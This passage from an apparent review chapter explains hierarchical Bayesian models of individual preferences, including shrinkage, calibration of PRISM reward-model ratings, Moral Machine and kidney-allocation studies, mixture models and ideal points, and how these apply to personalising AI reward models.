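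When there are enough people, partial pooling loses little accuracy by having to estimate the population's mean and variance. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives an example with 20 quantities whose true values vary as much as their measurement errors. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 20. Shrinkage reduces this to 10 if the analyst knows the population's mean and variance, and to 11.5 if the analyst has to estimate them.

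The method can be badly wrong when there are few people. For example, if the raw estimates have a variance of 0.9 and their average sampling variance is 1.0, the subtraction gives a negative t². Analysts usually then set t² to zero, which gives every evaluator the same estimate and treats all their differences as noise. This could easily happen with eight evaluators even if they really differed.

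Full Bayes keeps the priors on μ and t and averages over the values that remain plausible. In the case above, it would put much of the probability on small values of t² without settling on zero, so individual estimates would still differ a little. Its margins of error are also wider and more realistic because they include the uncertainty about the population. It requires more computation and a prior for t, and the choice of that prior matters most when there are few people.

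Many machine-learning projects use a shortcut: they penalise the size of individual deviations. As the textbook chapter explains, a penalty on squared size is equivalent to a Normal prior centred on zero. Minimising the prediction loss plus the penalty finds the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This is fast, but it gives a single value with no margin of error. The developer also has to choose the strength of the penalty, which takes the place of t².

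The formula for w doesn't hold exactly when the data are choices, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood isn't Normal. An evaluator who picks the warm reply three times out of three has no finite raw estimate, since raising θ always makes those choices more probable. The posterior still exists, and with the population in the worked example, the MAP estimate for this evaluator is 0.74, up from the population mean of 0.5.

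Statisticians usually compute a full posterior by simulation, using Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. A basic version starts with arbitrary values for all the parameters and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability. If a change would lower the probability to, for example, 30 per cent of its current value, it accepts the change 30 per cent of the time. The unknown constant in the posterior cancels out of these ratios, so there is no need to calculate it. In a hierarchical model, the steps can alternate between updating each person's values given the current μ and t, and updating μ and t given everyone's current values.

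After enough steps, the simulation draws each combination of parameter values roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of draws in which a statement is true then estimates the probability of that statement. For the evaluator whose estimate fell from 2.0 to 0.8, θ would be above zero in about 96 of every 100 draws, so the probability that this person prefers warm replies at all is about 96 per cent. Simulation is usually impractical for reward models, which have millions or billions of parameters. Developers can instead keep the network fixed and estimate a few extra numbers per person, or use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and is faster but less exact.

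### From exam scores to preferences

Psychologists who study testing faced the same problem long before AI developers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, traces the modelling of individual raters back to the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, whose 1960 model makes the probability of a correct answer a logistic function of the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. This has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with the question as the pupil's opponent. Later models also include a slope for each question, since some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones better than others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing the right answers, and researchers have since built hierarchical versions of these methods for people who label text.

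Market researchers use partial pooling to estimate how much each consumer values each feature of a product. In a typical study, each person makes a dozen or so choices between products that differ in price, brand and features. That is far too few choices to fit a separate model to each person. Hierarchical Bayesian models became popular for this purpose in the 1990s, when computers had become fast enough to run the simulations they require. Economists use a similar model, the mixed logit, which also assumes that each person's tastes come from a population distribution.

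Online crowd work also brought in evaluators who pay little attention. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, gave each item a common score and each evaluator a set of personal deviations. They added a position bias for evaluators who tend to click on one side of the screen. They assumed that most people have no deviation and a few have large ones, rather than assuming a Normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with everyone at the common scores and gradually adds deviations, beginning with the people who fit those scores worst.

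In one of their tests, people compared photographs and judged which face was older. One evaluator's ranking was largely the opposite of everyone else's, and Xu and colleagues recommend removing such a person. Another evaluator also departed strongly from the common ranking, but was right where it was wrong in judging a 51-year-old to be older than a 46-year-old. The assumption that most deviations are exactly zero suits a task like this, which has correct answers, better than it suits values, where most people probably deviate at least a little.

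### Calibrating the scores of 1,394 people

Raj applied partial pooling to PRISM in a single-author workshop paper. The method leaves an ordinary pooled reward model unchanged and learns how each evaluator turns its output into a score on the slider:

score = α_j × (reward model's output) + β_j + noise

The slope α_j measures how strongly evaluator j's scores respond to the reward model's output, and the offset β_j measures how high that person's scores are in general. Raj fitted both for each evaluator, then used empirical Bayes to shrink them towards the population means, with the weight t² / (t² + V). The test covered 1,394 people with at least six ratings each and measured how well the method predicted held-out ratings. The table gives the root mean squared error of these predictions, which measures the typical miss on the hundred-point scale, with extra weight on large misses.

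| Calibration | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One shared slope and offset | 25.52 |
| A separate fit for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Partial pooling did best, but most of the gain came from including individual terms. Moving from a shared calibration to separate fits removed 1.79 points of error, and shrinkage removed another 0.40. Raj's variance estimates help explain why shrinkage added less. Offsets have a variance of about 116 across people, and a single rating has a noise variance of about 552, so the population mean has only as much weight as about five of a person's own ratings. PRISM's participants gave about fifty ratings each, so their own data get a weight of about 0.91 and shrinkage changes their estimates only slightly.

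Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. When Raj limited the number of ratings per person, separate fits needed 20 ratings to match the shared calibration, while shrinkage beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the shared calibration. That shouldn't happen on average if the variances are correct, so the estimated weights were probably too high for so few ratings. Even with all the ratings, 28 per cent of people got worse predictions than they would have from the shared calibration.

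The improvement is also smaller under stricter tests. Compared with the shared calibration, shrinkage reduced error by 8.6 per cent when Raj held back ratings at random, 7.6 per cent when the method predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.9 per cent when it predicted the ratings in a whole conversation it had not seen. The last figure is probably the best guide to practice, since a chatbot has to predict reactions to new conversations.

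These adjustments don't change which replies the system ranks highest, because as long as a person's slope is positive, a reply with a higher output from the reward model also gets a higher predicted score from that person. The preferred reply ranked higher in 68.3 per cent of pairs both with the shared calibration and with shrinkage. A chatbot that chose the highest-scoring reply from a list would therefore give an atheist and a believer the same answer. The adjusted scores could still affect training, because the usual algorithms respond to how far apart the scores are as well as to their order.

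The method mostly learns how high or low each person tends to score. Shrinking only the offsets reduced error by 7.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for shrinking only the slopes. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's outputs so that they carried no information about the replies. Raj proposes that AI systems respect differences in calibration as a separate kind of pluralism. But the method does not distinguish a harsh rater from someone whom current chatbots serve badly.

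Raj got similar gains on a second set of human ratings, of how harmful prompts were, and with three different reward models. Results were mixed on another dataset, HelpSteer2. It doesn't identify its evaluators, so Raj used its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins for people. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the method reduced error by 42 per cent when the base model was Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 110 per cent with Yi-1.5-34B and by 171 per cent with Llama-3-8B. Outputs from the two failing reward models clustered around one or two values, which may have left too little variation for the calibration to use. We can learn little about human differences from these failures, since the "people" were scoring criteria, but they are a reason to check that a reward model's outputs vary before building on them.

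Raj also offers a formula that uses a short pilot study to forecast the gain, based on the variances and the number of ratings per person. It predicted 8.4 per cent for PRISM, close to the actual figure. For MultiPref, a dataset of five-point preference ratings that don't fit the Normal assumptions, it predicted 18 per cent, but the actual gain was 0.5 per cent.

### Strict and lenient clinicians

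A model can also include individual terms in order to remove them from the final answer. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, built a test of psychiatric decision-making for language models. On 57 questions about triage and documentation, they expected competent psychiatrists to disagree. Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each question from 0 to 100, and the team collected 657 sets of ratings. They converted the ratings to comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset γ_a and a slope α_a for each clinician:

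P(clinician a prefers answer i to answer k) = σ(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_k))

Each answer has a score β that is the same for every clinician. The slope measures how sharply a clinician separates good answers from bad ones. If one answer scores 1 unit higher than another, a clinician with a slope of 0.5 prefers it 62 per cent of the time, one with a slope of 1 prefers it 73 per cent of the time, and one with a slope of 2 prefers it 88 per cent of the time. Lamparth and colleagues use the offset to allow for clinicians who break ties more readily or accept fewer answers. The offset is harder to interpret than the slope, because a positive offset raises both the probability that i beats k and the probability that k beats i, and the two can add up to more than 1.

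The fitting procedure penalises slopes far from 1 and offsets far from 0, so it shrinks each clinician's estimates towards those of a standard evaluator. It produces MAP estimates rather than a full posterior, and it doesn't estimate the strength of the penalties from the data. Even if it did, data from only eight people would provide little information about how widely clinicians vary.

The team calculated the final preference for each answer from the shared scores, without the clinicians' terms. The answer that the question's author considered best was always in the top three of this ranking, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes put it lower. This modestly supports the hierarchical version. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, agreement with the author is an imperfect standard for questions with several defensible answers, and some of the authors were also among the eight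 raters.

The clinicians' terms describe how people rate, and the model cannot represent two clinicians who favour different answers for good reasons. A richer model can measure such differences directly. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians ranked nine diagnostic analyses of each case, and the statistical model included each physician's preferences for particular sources of analysis. These preferences explained 2.5 per cent of the variance in the rankings, while sources doing unusually well or badly on particular cases explained 9.3 per cent. But the model also included each physician's own scores for the analyses on seven dimensions, which may already have captured much of the physicians' disagreement.

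## Inferring moral values from a few judgments

Raj's calibration terms describe how evaluators use a rating scale. A hierarchical model can also estimate how much weight each person gives to moral considerations such as family ties or the number of lives at stake. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) proposed such a model to explain how children see a few people make a few choices, many of them hard to interpret, and learn moral principles that apply to people they have never met.

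### How a learner might infer moral principles

The theory describes a person's morality as a set of weights on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards people who return one's help) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). The weights are positive and add up to 1. How much person i cares about person j is

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_ip × f_p(i, j)

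where w_ip is i's weight on principle p, and f_p(i, j) is 1 if that relationship holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't. The term φ_ij covers any special attachment, such as love for a particular friend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has weights of 0.3 on self, 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on in-group and 0.1 on all people. Her brother belongs to the last three groups, so his welfare gets a weight of 0.7, while a foreign stranger's gets 0.1. The model then multiplies her own welfare by 0.3 and the weighted welfare of others by the remaining 0.7. Giving up 10 units so that her brother gains 20 has a value of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0.7 × 20, or 6.8, so she will probably do it. The same sacrifice for the stranger has a value of −1.6, so she probably won't. The model includes choice noise, so neither choice is certain.

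An observer infers a person's weights from her choices. After seeing the woman help her brother, the observer raises the estimate of the weight she places on kin, and can use it to predict how she will treat a sister the observer has never met. The model also assumes that the weights of people in the same group are normally distributed around the group's average, so the observer learns a little about her neighbours from her choice too.

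Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by its own relatives and group. It soon estimated their weights well but remained uncertain about the other group's. The data weren't especially sparse, since the smallest sample they illustrate has 500 decisions, an average of 25 per person.

The theory also explains how groups come to share values. Learners move their own weights towards those of the people they care about, starting with a caregiver, a process Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call external alignment. A child who adopts a parent's concern for the in-group begins to care about its other members, and so takes on some of their values too. This averaging makes the group's values more similar, but it can't produce values that nobody in the group already holds. Those can come from internal alignment, in which people revise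 their principles to fit their attachments, as a homophobic father might when he learns that his child is gay.

In simulations that began with narrow loyalties, a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone new. Impartial principles became dominant within three generations if people formed these attachments at random, and after about ten if they formed them mostly with people they already met often. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed. These simulations don't show that children learn this way, but they give a reason to model a group's members as draws from one distribution and to expect that distribution to change over time.

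### Modelling the Moral Machine

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the approach to judgments by real people. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group has up to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas, and the site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

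Kim and colleagues first list who survives under each option, as 24 counts covering the character types and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. They then convert the counts into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, adds one to "female" and one to "doctor". Each respondent i has a vector of weights w_i, one weight per feature, and the utility of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

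u_i(option) = w_i · features(option)

The probability of choosing to swerve is a logistic function of the difference in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i chooses to swerve) = σ(u_i(swerve) − u_i(stay))

In a hypothetical dilemma, swerving saves three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on red, and staying on course saves two adults and a child in the car. A respondent might give each life a weight of 1 and add 0.8 for a child, −0.3 for an elderly person and −0.2 for someone crossing on red. Swerving is then worth 3 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.5 and staying is worth 3.8, so this respondent would swerve about 9 per cent of the time. Someone who instead adds 0.3 for an elderly person, out of respect for age, would swerve 38 per cent of the time.

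The top level of the model is the population distribution for group g, which now covers all 18 weights together:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the group's average weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The covariance matrix Σ_g describes how much people's weights on each feature vary and how the weights on different features correlate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left out these correlations for simplicity, so in their simulations a person's unusual weight on kin did not help predict that person's other weights.

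Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, which a culture is likely to value together. If a person's weight on feature a is known, the best estimate of their weight on feature b is

E[w_b | w_a] = μ_b + ρ × (s_b / s_a) × (w_a − μ_a)

where the μs are the group averages, the s's are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, someone whose weight on infants is 1 unit above average has an expected weight on pregnant women 0.8 units above average. The model can make this estimate even if the person never judged a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it, and the uncertainty, measured as variance, falls by 64 per cent.

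The correlations take a lot of data to estimate. For 18 features, the matrix contains 18 variances and 153 correlations. Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 1,287 judgments from 99 Danish respondents, or fewer than eight judgments for each number in the matrix. The estimates therefore depend partly on the prior, which in their model mildly favours weak correlations. A strong correlation can also lead to wrong guesses about unusual people, such as someone who values infants highly but not pregnancy.

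### Eight judgments to predict five

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 judgments of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They treated each sample as a single group and compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What the weights apply to | Does each person have their own weights? | Do other people's answers help? |
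|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, by character | Characters and circumstances | No | Yes |
| Pooled, by feature | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Separate fits | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the two pooled models isolates the benefit of abstraction, which lets a judgment about a female doctor also inform predictions about other women and other doctors. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the pooled feature model to individual weights, and its advantage over separate fits to the group. Adding people improved every model except the separate fits. The paper graphs the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers, so it is better evidence that partial pooling helped than of how much it helped.

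The separate fits are a weak baseline because eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights. A session also has only two dilemmas aimed at each of six topics, such as age or social status, so a respondent's first eight judgments may include none that focus on age. The pooled feature model is a stronger baseline, but it lacks both individual weights and the covariance matrix, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Testing a hierarchical model without correlations would have separated their effects.

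Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. They estimated the weights of 1,727 respondents in the United States and measured how certain each of their 22,451 choices should have been by the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. They dropped responses that took more than two minutes. People took longer over dilemmas with predicted probabilities closer to 0.5, just as people take longer over close choices in many other kinds of decision. This suggests that the estimated utilities capture some of what makes a dilemma hard. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the check with a pooled model, so it doesn't show that the individual weights explain the result.

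### Adding up moral weights

The model adds up moral considerations, so saving four adults is worth exactly twice as much as saving two, and crossing on red counts equally against an adult and a child. Some people probably don't judge this way. Awad and colleagues point out that users could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. An additive model can approximate that rule by giving staying on course a very large weight. But to represent someone who counts crossing on red against adults and never against children, the model needs an extra feature for the combination, and each extra feature adds another weight to estimate from the same eight answers. With so little data, a model that is too simple can still predict better than a more realistic one.

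A weaker requirement is that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any model that gives each option a single score needs this. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a conference abstract, reports that the moral choices of all 28 people tested were consistent with transitive preferences, once the test allowed for error or uncertainty. This supports giving each option a score, but people could rank options transitively without adding up weights.

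### Who answered, and what counts as a group

People chose to visit the Moral Machine, and Awad and colleagues warn that their sample need not match any country's population. They think it may resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars first. A hierarchical model fitted to these data shrinks each estimate towards the average visitor. Among the 492,921 users who completed a survey, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion all had small effects on the nine preferences studied, and none reversed the direction of a preference. Reweighting by demographics would therefore probably change little, but it wouldn't correct for a difference between people who enjoy such dilemmas and people who find them distasteful.

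Kim and colleagues suggest that a group could be a country, a culture or a region. Awad and colleagues found that moral preferences differ between countries. They calculated nine average preferences for each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used an algorithm that merges similar countries step by step. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories under French influence. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The preference for saving humans over pets was also weaker in the Southern cluster. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers more similar to American ones (a rank correlation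 of 0.49).

These clusters compare averages, so they don't show how well a person's country predicts that person's judgments. Before clustering, the team also rescaled each preference to have the same spread across countries, so preferences that differ little between countries influence the clusters as much as those that differ a lot. Grouping people by country helps most when the differences between national averages are large relative to the differences between people in the same country. Kim and colleagues' prediction test doesn't show whether grouping by country helps, because it put each random sample of visitors into one group.

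### Whether moral judgments hold still

Kim and colleagues' model also gives each person one fixed set of weights. Their test could hardly have shown those weights changing, because each person made all 13 judgments in one session. The Moral Machine also draws from about 26 million possible dilemmas, so almost nobody sees the same one twice.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

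In the second study, people went against their own usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. The paper's estimate for controversial pairs across both studies is roughly 10 to 18 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time. If a survey asks only once, researchers can't tell whether the answer is the person's usual one.

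The logistic model predicts some of this inconsistency even for a person whose values don't change. If a person's utilities for two patients differ by 1.8, the model predicts that they will pick the less preferred patient 14 per cent of the time. In line with this, people were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority, and they took longer to give unusual answers. On one pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

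Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person in different sessions made the same prediction for 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. This suggests that people resemble themselves from day to day slightly more than they resemble one another, though the gap would probably have been wider with equal amounts of data. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, whereas the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more estimation error.

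As a benchmark, the team simulated people who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Models fitted to separate sessions from the same simulated person agreed on 89 per cent of pairs, so limited data could explain more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the rest to people changing how they decide, but it could also come from choice noise, which the simulated people didn't have.

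*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up by an overlapping team, with eight patient features and three to five sessions. It analyses the 404 of 1,410 recruits who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Participants went against their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to a person's different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which constant choice noise would not cause, though the effect was weak on average (a correlation of −0.12).

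Some people changed much more than others. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on the consistency of their repeated answers and on the agreement between their session models. A model fitted to a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. In most of the comparisons, predictions for the less stable people also got worse as more questions passed after training, so a developer who estimated their values once would have to do so again.

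In a related study with dilemmas closer to the Moral Machine's, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked people whether someone should sacrifice a few to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20 per cent later reversed their answer. All of these studies used hypothetical cases, and the kidney studies lasted days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about how people's values change over years or how doctors judge when they allocate real organs.

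### Using response times

Response times can help distinguish weak values from careless answers. In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues applied a model that psychologists use for quick decisions. It assumes that evidence for the two options builds up noisily from a neutral starting point, and that the person chooses an option when the evidence reaches the boundary on its side. The average speed of the build-up, called the drift, depends here on the person's moral weights and the features of the dilemma.

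In the standard version, with drift v, boundaries at a distance a on either side, and noise of variance 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing the favoured option and the average decision time are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) and T = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The choice probability is again logistic, but it depends only on the product of a and v. A person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1 picks the favoured option 73 per cent of the time, and so does a person with a drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 2. A model fitted only to choices would give them the same utilities. The second person takes four times as long, however, which shows that they have a weaker preference and answer more cautiously.

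Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues fitted their version to 6,500 judgments by 500 Moral Machine users. They report that it successfully predicted both choices and response times, but their one-page abstract gives no accuracy figures or comparison with the earlier model. Response times from a website are also hard to interpret, since a slow answer may mean that the person was reading about ten characters or was interrupted.

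Even precise timing wouldn't show why someone's answers change from week to week. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features of the kidney patients as the sessions went on. Perhaps they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps they were tired of the task. Giving more weight to recent answers would make sense in the first case but worsen the estimates in the second. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

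## Modelling populations with groups and minorities

Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine draws each person's moral weights from a Normal distribution, which has a single peak. This suits a population in which most people are close to the average and views become steadily rarer the further they are from it, but not a divided population. If most people like religious replies and a small minority dislike them just as strongly, hardly anyone is close to the average, but a Normal model still gives average values the highest probability.

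### When shrinkage reverses a minority view

Suppose 90 per cent of people have a value of +1 for religious content, so it raises their score for a reply by one unit, and the other 10 per cent have a value of −1. The population mean is 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An analyst who assumes a Normal population gives each person's data the usual weight, t² / (t² + V), where t² is the population variance and V is the sampling variance of the person's raw estimate.

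A member of the minority might have a raw estimate that is exactly right, at −1. If V is 0.36, the person's own data get a weight of 0.5, and the shrunken estimate is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1. If V is 1.0, the weight falls to 0.26 and the shrunken estimate becomes +0.32, which has the wrong sign. The model then predicts that this person will pick the religious reply 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 27 per cent.

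In a model with two clusters, the majority at +1 and the minority at −1, the only unknown about a person is which cluster they belong to. Before any answers, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the majority. A raw estimate of −1 is exp(2/V) times as likely to come from a minority member as from a majority member. If V is 0.36, that factor is about 259, so the probability that the person belongs to the minority is 97 per cent, and the probability-weighted average of the two clusters is −0.93. If V is 1.0, the factor is only 7.4, the probability is 45 per cent and the average is +0.10.

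| Sampling variance | Approximate number of comparisons | Estimate with a Normal population | Estimate with two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | +0.32 | +0.10 |
| 0.36 | 14 | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| 0.1 | 50 | −0.61 | −1.00 |

Both models use the same answers and have the same population mean and variance. They differ only in the assumed shape of the population distribution, yet with 14 comparisons the person's estimate is nearly neutral under the Normal model and firmly opposed under the two-cluster model. With more data, the shape matters less and both estimates approach −1. If the raw estimate stays at −1, the Normal model needs about 11 comparisons to get the sign right and the two-cluster model about six.

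Five comparisons are too few to show which group a person with a raw estimate of −1 belongs to, even when the model has the correct shape. Slightly more than half of these people belong to the majority and got that estimate by chance. The model's estimate of +0.10 for them is a value that nobody holds. The 45 per cent probability of a negative value is more useful, because it gives a developer a reason to ask another question before acting. The Normal model puts that probability at only 26 per cent.

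Shrinkage towards a Normal population still lowers the average error here. When V is 0.36, it cuts the expected squared error from 0.36 to 0.10 for members of the majority, but raises it to 0.90 for members of the minority. The average across the whole population falls to 0.18. Shrinkage similarly worsened the prediction for Roberto Clemente while improving predictions for other baseball players, but in this case it worsens the estimates for everyone who shares a particular view.

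The estimates are less accurate for people in smaller minorities. If only 1 per cent of people had a value of −1, the same raw estimate with a V of 0.36 would become +0.78 under the Normal model and −0.45 under the two-cluster model.

A Normal model of a population can also imply that some people have the opposite tendency when nobody does. *Some do and some don't?* gives an example from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and usually slow down if the word spells a different colour. If the average delay is 50 milliseconds and the standard deviation across people is 30, a Normal model predicts that about one person in 20 speeds up. The paper develops hierarchical models that test whether such people exist, or whether everyone slows down by varying amounts. An analyst could ask the same about honesty, which people may value to very different degrees without anyone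 preferring to be deceived.

### Adding known groups

The simplest way to represent a divided population is to add a level for groups the analyst already knows about, such as countries or religions. If g(j) is the group that person j belongs to, the model becomes

θ_j ~ Normal(μ_g(j), t_g²), μ_g ~ Normal(μ, s²)

Each person's estimate shrinks towards the average of their group, and each group's average shrinks towards the overall average. The estimate for a small group therefore draws on data from the other groups, which improves it if the groups are similar but otherwise hides how the small group differs. The model needs a group label for every person, including new users.

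Group labels improve estimates for people who are typical of their group but can worsen them for people who aren't. Suppose 30 per cent of people in one region hold the minority view in the example, compared with 5 per cent in the rest of the country. The region has a fifth of the population, so the overall share is still 10 per cent. With a V of 1.0, the estimate for a member of the minority in that region is now −0.24, which has the right sign. The estimate for a member of the minority elsewhere is +0.60, which is further from the truth than the +0.32 they got without groups.

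Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, criticise methods based on predefined groups because they can overlook variation within a group. The group labels may also carry little information. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, gave three language models the demographic details of PRISM participants and asked them to predict the participants' choices. The details raised the smallest model's accuracy from 51.7 to 55.0 per cent but made no clear difference to the largest model's, which went from 54.4 to 53.9. This test is better evidence of how well language models can use demographics than of how well a fitted statistical model could, but the result is consistent with the small demographic differences in PRISM's survey answers.

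### Finding groups in the answers

A mixture model infers the groups from people's answers. It replaces the single Normal population with a weighted sum of K Normal clusters:

p(θ) = Σ_k π_k × Normal(θ; μ_k, t_k²)

Here π_k is the share of people in cluster k, μ_k is the cluster's average and t_k² is the variance within it. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, and supplies answers linked to the people who gave them. A common fitting procedure starts with rough guesses for the clusters, calculates each person's probability of belonging to each one, re-estimates the clusters using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

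The two-cluster example put everyone at exactly +1 or −1, but a positive t_k² lets people in the same cluster differ. *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture approach to individual differences* combines both kinds of variation in psychology, with clusters for people who rely on different cognitive processes and hierarchical distributions for smaller differences among people who use the same one. *Assessing qualitative individual differences with Bayesian hierarchical latent-mixture models* defines three clusters in advance, for positive effects, negative effects and no effect. Each person's estimate then shrinks according to the cluster they probably belong to. The same three clusters could separate people who like religious replies, dislike them or don't care.

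The number of clusters is often hard to choose. Navarro and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling individual differences using Dirichlet processes*, let it grow with the data. Their model assumes that the groups in a sample are only some of a potentially infinite number. A Dirichlet process supplies the prior. Before the model takes the next person's answers into account, the probabilities that this person joins existing group k or starts a new group are

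P(joins group k) = n_k / (n + α) and P(starts a new group) = α / (n + α)

where n is the number of people so far, n_k is the number in group k, and α controls how readily new groups appear. With an α of 1, the prior expects about five groups among 100 people and about ten among 10,000. The person's answers then shift these probabilities towards the groups they fit.

An open-ended mixture can add a group for a minority that the analyst didn't anticipate. But new members are more likely to be assigned to large groups, so establishing a small group still requires clear evidence. The number of groups found also depends on α and the sample size, so it shouldn't be taken as a count of the moral outlooks in a society. Both kinds of mixture can find groups where none exist. For example, two or three overlapping clusters may best fit a single skewed distribution in which many people are nearly indifferent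 and a long tail are enthusiasts.

Clusters also become unwieldy when people differ in many ways at once. If people could be for or against each of ten features independently, there would be 1,024 combinations, far too many to estimate as separate groups. A model can instead give each person a position on several scales.

### Ideal points

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed representing a person's preferences by an ideal point, a location in the same space as the options. People prefer options closer to their own ideal point. With a logistic link, the probability that person j prefers reply A to reply B is

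P(j prefers A to B) = σ(‖x_B − u_j‖² − ‖x_A − u_j‖²)

where x_A and x_B are lists of numbers describing the replies, u_j is the person's ideal point and ‖ ‖ denotes distance. Suppose the only feature is length and a user's ideal is 300 words. Measured in hundreds of words, a 400-word reply is at a squared distance of 1 and a 100-word reply is at a squared distance of 4. The difference is 3, so the user picks the longer reply 95 per cent of the time. The same user would prefer 400 words to 800. A single positive or negative weight on length can't represent both choices, because it makes longer replies either always better or always worse.

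With several features, the model also has to determine how much each one contributes to distance. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, assume that people have different ideal points but share one metric, a matrix M that weights the features and their combinations:

distance² = (x − u_j)ᵀ M (x − u_j)

Sharing the metric greatly reduces the number of questions each person must answer. With d features, M contains d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point contains d. Canal and colleagues first consider an idealised case in which every answer reveals the exact difference between two squared distances. With ten features, one person alone must then answer at least 65 questions. A hundred people who share a metric need only about 10.6 each on average, barely more than the ten required for their own ideal points. Real choices reveal less than exact distances, so each person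 must answer more questions, but the number still grows in proportion to d instead of d².

For some sets of options, even unlimited comparisons can't uniquely identify the metric and the ideal points. In one of Canal and colleagues' examples, each option has a single feature that no other option has, and every user's ideal point is equally far from all the options. Every comparison is then a tie, so the comparisons can't determine the scale of the metric or where each user's ideal point lies on the line of points equally far from all the options.

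The shared metric is also a strong assumption. If one evaluator cares about tone and ignores length, while another does the opposite, the model needs a different metric for each of them as well as a different ideal point. Since every person's score falls with distance from a single point, the model also can't represent someone who wants either a one-line answer or a full essay but nothing in between.

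Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, combine ideal points with a small set of prototypes. Person j's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points,

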